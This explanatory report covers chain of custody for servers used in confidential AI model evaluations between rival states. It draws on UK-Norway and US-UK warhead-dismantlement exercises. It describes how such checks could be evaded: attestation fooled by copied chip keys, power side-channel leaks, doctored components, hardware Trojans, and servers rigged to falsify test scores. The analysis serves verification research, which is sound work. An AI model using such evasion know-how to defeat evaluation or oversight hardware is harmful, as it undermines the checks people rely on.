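# Chain of custody for AI evaluation hardware, from the vendor's stock to a jointly guarded site

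## Why rival states would need to track a server from stock to test site

A chain of custody is an unbroken, documented record showing that an item has not been swapped or altered between two stated points. Police forces keep one for evidence, and arms-control researchers have tried to keep one for nuclear warheads on their way to dismantlement. Researchers who study how states could check each other's AI programmes now have a use for the same kind of record, to track evaluation hardware. This hardware consists of the servers that run a confidential test of an AI model, including their accelerators (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), memory, firmware and network parts.

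The need to track a server arises in a fairly narrow situation, where two rival states want to test a model together, neither will show the other its secrets, and the test has to run on machines that neither has altered. One way to get such machines is to draw servers jointly and at random from a vendor's stock, ship them sealed under escort by both states, and test them on arrival.

### A test with secrets on both sides

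Suppose state A has trained a model, and state B wants evidence that the model cannot guide someone through making a biological weapon. A holds the weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces, and wants to keep them secret because anyone who copies them has the model. B holds the test questions, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons for B to keep them secret. Questions that test for knowledge of biological weapons may themselves contain such knowledge. And if A sees the questions beforehand, A can train the model to pass them without removing the ability they were meant to detect.

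So the weights and the questions have to be on the same machine, and each owner loses something if that machine leaks them. The machine could also falsify the results. A would gain from a server that secretly runs a weaker model, or that swaps incriminating answers for harmless ones before B's scoring code reads them. B would gain from a server that makes A's model look more dangerous than it is, since a failing score gives B grounds to demand that A withdraw it. An altered server is one that somebody has substituted or tampered with so that it leaks secrets or falsifies results. A check for one fault may miss the other, because a server can leak every question and still report the scores correctly.

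Cooperating parties have already rehearsed this kind of test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. Both went into a protected area of a computer that would run only code Anthropic and the institute had approved. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute could not read the model's weights. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours. As stand-ins for secret material, the trial used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and questions from a public dataset.

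Beers and Toner conclude that the foundational research problems are solved and that the remaining work is engineering. That seems about right for a company and a friendly government, since neither had much reason to attack the computer. Two rival intelligence services would have strong reasons to attack it, and the trial was not designed to test what would happen if they did.

### What attestation proves, and about which machine

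The protected area in that trial is a trusted execution environment: a hardware-protected part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA sells its version under the name "confidential computing". The environment is of little use to a distant party without attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware and software it is running, based on a secret key inside it. In a model test the two would work together roughly like this:

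1. The manufacturer arranges for each chip to hold its own secret key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of its firmware and of the evaluation code, and signs it with the secret key.
3. A and B each check the signature, and compare the fingerprint with that of the code they agreed on.
4. If both are satisfied, A sends the weights and B sends the questions, encrypted so that only this protected environment can read them.

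The same method also helps if A might submit a tamer model than the one it uses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that the chip also sign a hash of the model's weights. An inspector could then compare this hash with one taken where A trains or deploys the model.

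All of these steps depend on the chip in step 1 being the one it seems to be. If someone copied its secret key before the test, a different machine could sign a valid statement about software it is not running, and B would send its questions to that machine. Someone could also have added a component that the fingerprint does not cover. The signature would be genuine and the server would run the agreed software, but data would still leak. The component need not touch the processor, and a doctored power supply might be enough. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) notes that an attacker who samples a graphics chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from an AI workload despite confidential computing.

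Both reports note that NVIDIA does not design its confidential computing to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart add that current AI chips have not been through the years of real-world attack that would justify confidence in them. Harack and colleagues advise planners to assume that a great power with unrestricted physical access can defeat any safeguard built into hardware. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the United States or China when state secrets are involved.

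Attestation is still useful because it works well for tying software to a chip, provided the chip is sound. But it is evidence only about the present state of some of the machine's parts. The states also need to know who has had the machine and what they did to it, and a custody record is meant to supply that history.

### Each state is host and inspector

Arms-control specialists divide the problem of trusting equipment into authentication and certification. Authentication is how a party assures itself that equipment is genuine and unaltered and that it reports accurately. Certification is how a party assures itself that equipment is safe to use near its secrets and will not leak them.

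In a warhead inspection, each side's role determines how it checks the radiation detector. The host owns the warhead and certifies the detector because it worries that the device will carry away details of the warhead's design. The inspector authenticates the detector because it worries that the host has rigged it to register a warhead where there is only a dummy.

In a model test, by contrast, each state must both certify and authenticate the server. A must certify it because A's weights will be loaded onto it, and authenticate it because B might have rigged it to fail the model. B must certify it to protect its test questions, and authenticate it because A might have rigged it to pass the model.

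Authenticating a server conflicts with certifying it. To authenticate a server properly, a state would like to take it somewhere private, open it and probe the boards with methods it would rather not reveal. But a state that has been alone with the server has had a chance to alter it, so the other state can no longer certify or authenticate it. British, Norwegian and American teams faced a version of this conflict in their warhead-dismantlement exercises. For AI servers, the conflict is worse in one respect because both states want time alone with the hardware.

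Two arrangements follow fairly directly. One is dual custody, under which neither state is ever alone with a machine that will be used. The other is to separate the machines that the states examine from those they install. Each state can then cut up its share of the servers in its own laboratory, even layer by layer, because those servers will never hold secrets. This gives it only indirect evidence about the installed servers, and what it can infer depends on how the states chose which servers to examine and which to install.

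### The data centre that the literature asks for

Proposals for AI verification tend to start with a building already full of trusted machines. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral mutually verified data centre, controlled by a third state or an international body. Both rivals inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves without the consent of both. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy all the memory in the building if it fears a raid. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start at once, but they also identify security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. They treat the feasibility of such a centre as a major crux for the whole field.

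Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted data centre, where the parties consider it very unlikely that sensitive information will leak. They estimate that designing and implementing one would take one to six years, assuming political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They wrote this in November 2024. Two years later no such centre exists, but that sort of political will has been absent too, so the estimate has not really been tested.

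Their reason for the difficulty matters more for custody. They expect that the parties will struggle to gain mutual confidence in existing chips, and say that new ones could be needed. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, repeats the doubt about existing chips and well-resourced states. Scher and Thiergart suggest that lower-tech measures could partly substitute for better chips in the short term: limiting how much information can leave the building, and staffing it with people who have little outside contact. These measures are sensible against leaks but do much less about false results, because a server rigged to pass A's model works just as well in a sealed building as in an open one.

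Neither report explains in any detail how trusted machines would get to the site. Scher and Thiergart have a one-line entry on chain of custody for chips, in which firms document the transfer and storage of components. That would be a commercial record, kept by companies that one of the two states may well control. Harack and colleagues come closer. To protect the secret keys, they propose monitoring chips from fabrication through installation and use. They also explain that sampling alone may not be enough because, under some threats, a single modified machine inside the trusted area could expose large amounts of unencrypted data. Under such a threat, knowing that fifteen of sixteen servers are sound would be of little use to B.

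Some researchers would rather avoid the problem, and look for designs in which the rivals need not trust the same processor. Examples are *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) and Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

### What anyone has actually tried

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported running a joint custody chain for AI servers, even as an exercise, and no government appears to have officially proposed one.

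The United States and China have made limited diplomatic progress on AI. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The nearest thing to a joint technical agenda is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published on 24 November. It compares verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and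 testing.

Engineers are still piloting ways to verify what AI hardware is used for. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a summer 2026 account by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo is fitting a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips with taps on the network cables, so that a checker can recompute samples of the work and compare the results. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed on H100 servers inside a research cluster, where an independent, government-funded red team tries to break the verification system. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* commits the company to publishing the results whether or not the red team succeeds, without seeing the test plan in advance. This would be a good way to test a custody chain too. But the pilots test claims about what a cluster does, such as that it ran a finished model and trained nothing.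 They don't test how the servers reached the rack or who had them before that.

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* sets out a national programme to develop better protection for model weights. The programme's results might well be useful at a shared site, but a state that protects its own weights on its own premises does not have to convince a rival of anything.

### An example with 400 servers

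There is no real case to follow, so this example is invented. A vendor has 400 identical servers in stock. States A and B jointly draw 36 of them at random. Sixteen go to the test site for installation. Each state examines another eight, which are never used again. The last four are spares in case a server fails or arrives with a broken seal. The other 364 stay with the vendor.

The numbers are illustrative but plausible. If each server carries eight accelerators, as is common, the site ends up with 128. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that dozens to low hundreds of well-connected chips were enough to run a large model efficiently, and running the model is most of what a test requires.

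The vendor is based in A, or in a country allied to A. This reflects the actual market, where a few companies dominate and each has a home government. A would be the United States for NVIDIA's servers and China for Huawei's. Before the draw, A has a much better opportunity to tamper than B, because its agencies can put pressure on the vendor or place people inside it, and they may have months to work on the stock. B's best chances come later, during transport and at the site. But A also has to worry about the period before the draw, since B may have an agent in the factory or at one of the vendor's suppliers.

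Custody in the example begins at the draw and ends when the servers pass an agreed set of checks, called the acceptance test, and both states accept them at the site. A perfect record between those two points would show that the sixteen installed servers are the ones the states drew, but not that they were sound at the draw. This gap is known as the initialization problem, and B has more reason than A to worry about it because of where the vendor is located.

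## What the warhead dismantlement exercises tested and found

Between 2002 and 2011, British, Norwegian and American specialists ran exercises in which one team played a country giving up nuclear weapons and another played foreign inspectors. In the fuller exercises, the inspectors tried to keep track of a weapon while the hosts took it apart, without learning how it worked. These are probably the best public rehearsals of two states jointly keeping a chain of custody. The teams tracked the weapon fairly well but had more trouble with the inspectors' own equipment. That trouble is relevant here because a server on which two states test an AI model is more like the equipment than the weapon.

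### Torland and Luvania, 2008–09

The UK and Norway began working together on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007. No nuclear-armed state had tried this kind of research with a state that had no nuclear weapons, according to their 2010 working paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative*. In the exercise, Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear-armed country that intended to dismantle its last ten "Odin" gravity bombs. The UK played Luvania, a fictional country without nuclear weapons, which would verify the dismantlement of one of them. Swapping roles helped keep real weapons knowledge out of the exercise and let each team see the problem from the other side. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope, in place of plutonium.

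After a familiarization visit in December 2008, the British inspectors came back in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which took several days. The custody procedure went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors swept the dismantlement rooms with gamma and neutron monitors to check for hidden radioactive material. Torland's staff then sealed the rooms from the inside under the inspectors' supervision.
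2. Torland presented the weapon in a closed container. An information barrier (a detector that shows only a green or a red light, and then deletes its data) tested whether the container held the declared material.
3. After each stage of dismantlement, Torland presented the radioactive part in a different sealed container, and the inspectors repeated the test.
4. The inspectors checked every other container for radiation. A container could leave only if they found none.
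5. Each night the radioactive part went into a secured store, and at the end Torland moved it to a monitored one.

The teams used the information barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the material. Luvania reported that it had kept the chain of custody unbroken and had "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the declared process.

There are good reasons to discount this. Norway and the United Kingdom admit to "obvious weaknesses" in the verification methods and the host's security. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Torland had covered some of its tools, and the covers could have hidden a shielded container for smuggling material out. The teams also identified several moments when Torland might have diverted material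 or faked a reading.

The largest gap was in the equipment. Torland supplied everything that the inspectors used in the secure area, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. The players simply assumed that somebody had done so beforehand. The information barrier was a partial exception because the two countries had designed it together. But a real host that wanted to cheat might well start by rigging the detectors, and the exercise did not test for that. (It also left open the initialization problem, since no measurement could show that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place.)

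### The same treaty with a less helpful host

In December 2010 the two countries ran the scenario again at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which runs Britain's warhead programme. This time the UK played Torland and Norway played the inspectors. The planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they had little experience of inspections, and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. The exercise covered only a familiarization visit to a storage building.

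Torland refused to hand over building plans, describe how the weapon's container was made, or discuss transport. It supplied and operated all the equipment. It also limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing rules on explosives and radiation, but also because a small group on a short visit was easier to control. Changing into protective clothing used up much of that time. Luvania had taken "the facility" to mean the room with the container in it, while Torland meant the whole building, including the changing area.

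The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* reports that the inspectors met their objectives but had low confidence in the results. They could not work out how Torland might remove material from the building, or whether it could fool a radiation detector there. They won one concession on equipment, a trial in which they picked seals at random from the host's supply, but both sides lost sight of the chosen seals at some points before use. Norway and the United Kingdom's later review, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), is harsher about the visit as a whole, reporting that the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the facility and that nobody developed a suitable inspection strategy.

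The site, the task and the roles had changed along with the host's attitude, so the drop in confidence can't be put down to attitude alone. Still, the 2010 exercise seems a much better guide than the 2009 one for two states that are rivals in AI. The 2015 review separates trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence, and it warns that familiarity can lead a team to mistake one for the other. Some of the British inspectors' high confidence in 2009 was probably trust, since they had friendly hosts and called the hosts' cooperation "exemplary".

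### Inside working weapons plants

American and British teams could make their exercises more realistic because a 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange classified nuclear information. If a method for protecting secrets failed, they would reach only people the agreement already covered. The *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control*, from America's National Nuclear Security Administration, describes four exercises.

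The first two exercises were familiarization visits. In May 2002 an American team went into the part of AWE's Burghfield plant where staff assemble and take apart warheads. Minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. Selected plant workers answered the visitors' questions directly and gave away nothing sensitive. In February 2006 British visitors went to the Pantex plant in Texas, where the hosts had scripted their answers. The visitors wondered at first whether they were talking to real employees, but their confidence rose as they got more information. Pantex could not have given the same access to visitors without clearance, so a rival would have seen less.

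During a two-week visit to Burghfield in September 2008, the teams tried to set up a chain of custody for dismantling two warheads, one uranium-based and one plutonium-based. The teams only imagined the continuous video surveillance, and an American physicist stood in for the information barrier. One lesson was that inspectors on successive shifts have to hand over information carefully, as would anyone guarding a shipment around the clock.

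The most ambitious exercise was Warhead Monitored Dismantlement. Unlike the teams in earlier exercises, its American and British teams set out to run a full chain of custody and also to authenticate the equipment. The British played Avalonia, the host country, and the Americans played Tachonia, which would monitor the dismantlement of Avalonia's warhead. The teams spent 18 months negotiating an agreement and choosing equipment before the final inspection, held at Burghfield in November 2011. The hosts then dismantled a detailed mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives.

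The most sensitive stage, disassembly, took place inside a temporary enclosure called a Room-within-a-Room. The enclosure hid the work from the inspectors and gave them a boundary to monitor with cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals, unique identifiers and radiation portals (gates that detect radioactive material passing through). The inspectors did not need to see the disassembly as long as they could account for everything that crossed the boundary. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) records general agreement that the approach was effective but the individual technologies needed more development.

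### Who gets the detector last

The 2011 exercise also drew attention to the conflict between the host's certification of equipment and the inspectors' authentication of it. When one side checks equipment in private, it has a chance to alter it, so the other side can no longer rely on its own earlier check. If the hosts privately examine a detector that the inspectors brought, the inspectors will want to check it again in private, and then the hosts will need to re-examine it.

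*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) traces the problem to both sides wanting the last private inspection. Usually one side gets its way. In most International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, for example, the inspectors design, build and authenticate their own instruments and then let the host certify them. When treaty partners are equals, neither has much reason to accept the weaker position.

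In 2011 a dispute over equipment authentication soured relations between inspectors and hosts, even though the U.S. and U.K. are close allies. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes the dispute, and *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes the key passages. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their authentication tests or their reasons for rejecting a piece of equipment. The hosts thought they had an equal stake in the tests, since a badly handled one could make an honest country look like it was cheating. The inspectors found the hosts' questions controlling and rebuffed them, which led the hosts to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

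The hosts' concern was valid and would also apply to servers. If B alone decides which servers pass authentication, it can reject good ones to delay a test that A's model would pass. The states would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure and who decides.

### Building the equipment together

The main remedy to come out of this work is joint development, so that neither side has to judge a device the other invented. Both sides design the equipment together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy.

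MacArthur and colleagues compared what the two sides would want from such a design and found nearly the same requirements. Both want equipment that is simple and modular, does nothing beyond its agreed job, and allows full inspection of every component. Neither can accept a "black box" that only the other side understands. The two sides can therefore agree on a design fairly easily. It is harder to establish who has been alone with the finished device, and a sound design does not prove that a particular copy follows it. MacArthur and colleagues therefore combine joint development with a random choice of which copies to use and which to take apart. They acknowledge that the earlier project they cite explored some of the issues but was not a true joint development.

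The UK–Norway information barrier illustrates the effort involved. It is a battery-powered box, made from standard electronic parts, that only analyses gamma radiation. Work began in 2007. By 2009 the box could recognise cobalt-60, and in 2012 the developers tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level assembly code, to see which was easier to authenticate. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool and expected operational use to be challenging. They added that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and then keeping custody of it, are elaborate and time-consuming.

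The United States and the UK started a similar project in 2013, the Portal Monitor for Arms Control. They wanted a portal that could detect small amounts of fissile material, that a host could certify for use in its plant, and that an inspector could authenticate. They also wanted to show how both sides could maintain their assurance from design through use. When the joint report appeared, the two governments had not yet demonstrated the first version in a weapons facility.

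### Exercises since 2011

Norway, Sweden, the UK and the US later formed a partnership called the Quad. According to a Quad statement, it ran an exercise called LETTERPRESS in October 2017, after two years of preparation, at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons storage base in England. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a multinational inspection body worked well in the exercise, and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. This is encouraging for proposals to have a third country help guard servers.

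The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a larger group, drew more than 100 experts from 24 countries and the European Union to its December 2018 meeting, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that multinational monitoring of warhead dismantlement should be possible, although tough challenges remain. The written procedures for exercises have also become more detailed. The *nudive2022 supplement*, which documents the 2022 NuDiVe exercise, sets out separate procedures for portal monitors, cameras, radiation sweeps, moving containers, and entering and leaving the dismantlement room. Similar documentation would probably have helped the 2010 teams, who had different ideas of what "the facility" meant.

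Equipment is still a difficulty. *Advanced Portal Monitoring for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (2024) says that more capable portals could follow items in more complex settings, but that their designers must then extend the information barriers and tamper protection. *Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications*, a 2025 report by American laboratories with South Korean and Australian agencies, treats portals as one option among several. Benz and Tolk (2018) write in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that researchers had already worked on authentication and certification for 30 years, so a quick solution for servers would be surprising.

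The American, British, Norwegian and Swedish teams were also on friendly terms. Rivals have had some contact on the subject. A timeline by AWE (2016) lists a 2014 exchange with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, China's nuclear weapons laboratory. From 1993 to 2013, Russia let the United States monitor the dilution of uranium from Russian weapons into reactor fuel. This was real monitoring between former enemies, but it covered bulk material, which doesn't have to work properly afterwards.

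### Why a server is more like the detector than the warhead

The exercises relied heavily on radiation measurements. In 2009 these let the inspectors confirm that one container held the declared material and that no other did, and in 2011 the portals depended on them. A server has no signature comparable to radiation. Weighing or X-raying it may expose a crude fake, but an altered server might differ from a sound one only in some firmware or one tiny component. Even with warheads, the National Nuclear Security Administration considers absence harder to confirm than presence, because shielding can block a signal. To show that no material is anywhere else, the inspectors have to define and measure "everywhere". For a server, the states have to establish that nothing has been altered, without knowing what signal an alteration would give off.

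Custody of a warhead can also meet a lower standard, because inspectors only have to follow the warhead. If Torland had scratched the casing or swapped a bolt, Luvania's conclusion would have stood, provided that the radioactive part reached the store. A server has to keep working faithfully after custody ends, and a small change can make it useless for the test. Altering a server might take only a few minutes with a cable, whereas stealing a warhead's core requires getting a heavy radioactive object out of a guarded building. Gaps in custody that warhead inspectors could tolerate might therefore be far too large to protect B's test questions or A's weights.

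Secrecy is at first a smaller obstacle to inspecting servers than to inspecting warheads. A warhead's design is secret from the inspectors, which explains the covers, the refused building plans and much else in Torland's behaviour in 2010. A new server holds neither state's secrets until A loads the weights and B loads the questions. Until then, both can photograph it, X-ray it and open it in each other's presence. Servers are also sold commercially, so B may be able to buy an identical one and study it for months, if export rules allow. The vendor will still want to protect its chip designs and source code, and A may back the vendor, but this hinders inspection less than nuclear secrecy does.

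Like the detector, a server has to report truthfully and leak nothing, so the conflict over private checks applies to it too. Joint development is the best remedy for that conflict, but it is mostly unavailable for servers. Two rivals cannot realistically design a competitive AI accelerator together, and developing new chips, which Scher and Thiergart suggest may be necessary, could take a long time. The states could more plausibly work together on smaller things such as crates, seals, test instruments and written procedures.

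Existing servers also fail to meet most of the requirements for equipment that both sides can trust. They are complex, do far more than the agreed job, and have parts that outsiders cannot inspect. The slides for the 2012 talk by MacArthur and colleagues list "no secret keys" as a requirement, but attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) points out that processors are likely to be the most complex part of a monitoring system and so the hardest to verify, and an AI server consists mostly of processors.

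Inspectors can check a simple device by looking at it or X-raying it, but this doesn't work for firmware and programmable chips. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), Brotz proposes that inspectors follow the development instead. They compare the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, then the board layout with the diagram, then the finished board with the layout. At each stage they check whether the device does everything the states agreed and nothing more. If one side presents a finished device, the inspections may be harder and their results less certain. Both states are in roughly that position when they buy a commercial server, because the vendor has already built it.

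Brotz treats a bought monitoring device as belonging to whichever party last had sole control of it, so a commercial device is not neutral just because neither state made it. If B applies this rule cautiously to the 400 servers in the example, it should treat the whole stock as A's equipment until the draw, because A has influence over the vendor.

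## Whether the hardware was sound before custody began

When the escorts hand over the sixteen servers at the test site, A and B want to conclude that the machines are sound. Their argument would go like this:

1. The server was sound when custody began.
2. The server at the site is the same one.
3. Nobody altered it on the way.
4. Therefore, the server is sound now.

The argument is valid, but custody supports only two of its premises. Serial numbers, tags and photographs help show that it is the same server, and seals and guards help show that nobody altered it. None of these is evidence about what was inside the case when custody began, which is the initialization problem again.

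B therefore can't be more confident that a server is sound at the site than it was when the server was drawn from the vendor's stock. Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that a server was sound in the vendor's warehouse, and a 95% chance that a sound server stays sound in transit. B should then put the chance that the server arrives sound at 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. Perfect seals and guards would raise that only to 80%. If B mainly doubts the vendor, better seals are a poor use of its money.

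### What Luvania could not confirm

In the 2009 exercise, Luvania reported unbroken custody but could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. Norway and the United Kingdom mention that some seals peeled off painted walls, but better glue would not have helped Luvania confirm what the object was.

Torland tried to fill the gap with documents. It gave the inspectors a redacted history of the bomb with a serial number, dates and signatures, and let a few of them see the outer casing. The inspectors could check that the documents matched the object, but Torland had supplied both, so a match showed only that Torland was consistent. Norway and the United Kingdom thought such documents had limited value without supporting measurements. They also thought that even an improved information barrier, able to check the grade and amount of plutonium, could show only that the object was consistent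 with a weapon. They were fairly optimistic about custody itself, given better technology, but had no technical solution to the initialization problem.

A server also comes with papers: an invoice, a serial number and an attestation signed by the chip. The attestation is much harder to forge than Torland's documents, but the vendor arranged for the key that signs it, so B still relies on the vendor to vouch for its own product.

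B gets eight servers to destroy, an advantage over Luvania, which never got a spare Odin to cut open. But Luvania only had to establish that the object was what Torland declared. B has to check whether the servers match the vendor's design and also whether that design is secure. A server can be the declared model, built exactly to the design, and still leak B's questions because the design has a security flaw.

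### Where a flaw can enter before the warehouse

*Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey of malicious changes to chips, covers attacks by a company's own design team, by suppliers of design blocks, through design software, and during fabrication, testing and distribution. Building a server also involves packaging the chips, assembling the boards and loading the firmware.

| Where the flaw enters | Example | Servers affected | Would taking a unit apart reveal it? |
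|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A hidden command that opens protected memory | All | Only if examiners understand the design well enough to spot it |
| Fabrication | A few swapped logic cells | All chips from the same masks | Perhaps, if examiners have the design files |
| Packaging | An extra chip beside the memory | A batch or a few units | Probably, if the unit is one that examiners open |
| Board assembly | A doctored power supply | A batch or a few units | Probably, if the unit is one that examiners open |
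| Firmware | Code that disables a check | All or a few units | Only if examiners read out the memory |
| Signing keys | A copy of a key in an agency's hands | All or a few units | No |

How much B can learn from destroying eight of the 400 servers depends on how many have the flaw. If all 400 have it, B's eight will too, and whether B finds it depends on B's skill, but if only three have it, B's eight will probably include none of them.

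Design flaws are the hardest for B to deal with. A's agencies could exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, particularly if the vendor told them about it first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. The paper also points out that hardware security research often trusts the designer but not the manufacturer. This is awkward for B because the designer is the company A has the most influence over.

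Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one employee with access to the production files could swap a few cells without the rest of the factory cooperating. An outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry could do the same. The normal production process would then copy the change into every chip.

Firmware is easier to change than silicon, but the code that runs first is often burned into the chip, where nobody can update it. This code also helps report on itself, so a malicious version might hide its own faults. Baker and colleagues suggest that examiners may have to strip down and scan the memory that stores it.

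A copied signing key is in some ways the worst case. The designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates, so anyone with a copy of its key can write an update that every genuine chip will accept. A copy of an individual chip's key would let another machine impersonate that chip. In both cases the server is physically unchanged, so B could examine all 400 servers without finding anything wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking keys that may be compromised, a standard function of cryptographic systems. But B has to suspect a key before it can ask for this, and someone still has to issue the replacement.

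### Looking inside a chip

B can't just look inside the chips in the sixteen servers the states will use. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image a leading chip, which has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. X-ray tomography comes closest. Dorschel and colleagues say that it could in theory check each chip without destroying it, but that so far it either needs a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, or has limited resolution.

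Destructive examination gives a much better view, but of chips that nobody will use. Harack and colleagues also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical. B could take apart dozens of accelerators, find all of them sound, and still have no guarantee about the next one. (Both problems apply to complex chips. Examiners can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, which is good news for the simpler electronics in seals and test instruments.)

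Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, although they class the necessary work as technically ambitious. The full examination would go roughly as follows:

1. Examiners draw chips at random, strip them layer by layer (called delayering) and scan each layer with an electron microscope.
2. They check that the images match the layout that the vendor says it sent to the foundry.
3. They reconstruct the circuit from the layout and check that it matches the vendor's design, with nothing added.
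4. They search the design itself for backdoors.

Companies already delayer chips to investigate failures and to fight intellectual property cases, so B would not have to invent the methods. Companies do not routinely perform the last step, which depends on the vendor disclosing its design. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure might harm the vendor less than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips.

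Speed is another obstacle, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose working in parallel. Examiners could strip many copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and scan them all at once. They could also examine several copies of the same layer together to reduce noise, and use many electron beams on each. All of this would require more equipment and more chips.

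In the example, B's eight servers contain 64 accelerators. If B scanned one layer per chip, it could run out of accelerators before it had a complete picture. It could scan several layers of each chip instead, but that would be slower. The more serious drawback is that a picture pieced together from many chips shows what they have in common. If someone had altered just one of the 64, B would notice only if it had scanned the altered layer of that chip. Scanning chips in parallel therefore works well for finding flaws in the design or the masks, but poorly for finding a few doctored units.

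Baker and colleagues also propose a shortcut of scanning only critical components, such as a security module that holds the keys. This would save a great deal of work on a chip with such a module, but they report that leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's, lack one and use a broader-purpose processor for security functions. Even a flawless module would not stop a leak through the memory, network parts or power supply.

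### How often examiners find altered chips

The best public measurements come from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. One team made ten small changes for each of four chips, and a second team had to find them. Each change either added a logic cell (a small standard building block of a circuit) or replaced one cell with another. The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with the design file.

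| Manufacturing process | Changes found | False alarms | Area photographed | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

Finding 37 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and the false alarms are manageable, since a person can look at a few hundred suspect cells. But the task was easier than B's would be. The searchers had the design files, because a member of the team had designed the chips. The changes were at random positions, whereas an intelligence service would choose the ones that were hardest to see. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team changed the design files afterwards, instead of altering the chips, so that the two no longer matched.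 This is a fair test of whether software can spot a mismatch, but it leaves out whatever else a real saboteur might do during manufacturing.

AI accelerators are also much larger and more intricate. Manufacturers make them with processes labelled around 5 nm or less, several generations beyond 28 nm, and a large accelerator chip covers about 800 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a single layer. That is only a crude guide, because a state laboratory could afford more and faster microscopes.

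Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same photographs in 2026 to find out whether better images would solve the problem. They compared cells by the positions of their vias, the vertical connections between layers, and averaged over many copies of each cell to remove noise. Their method found all forty changes, including the three the original team had missed, but it raised more false alarms on the 65 nm chip.

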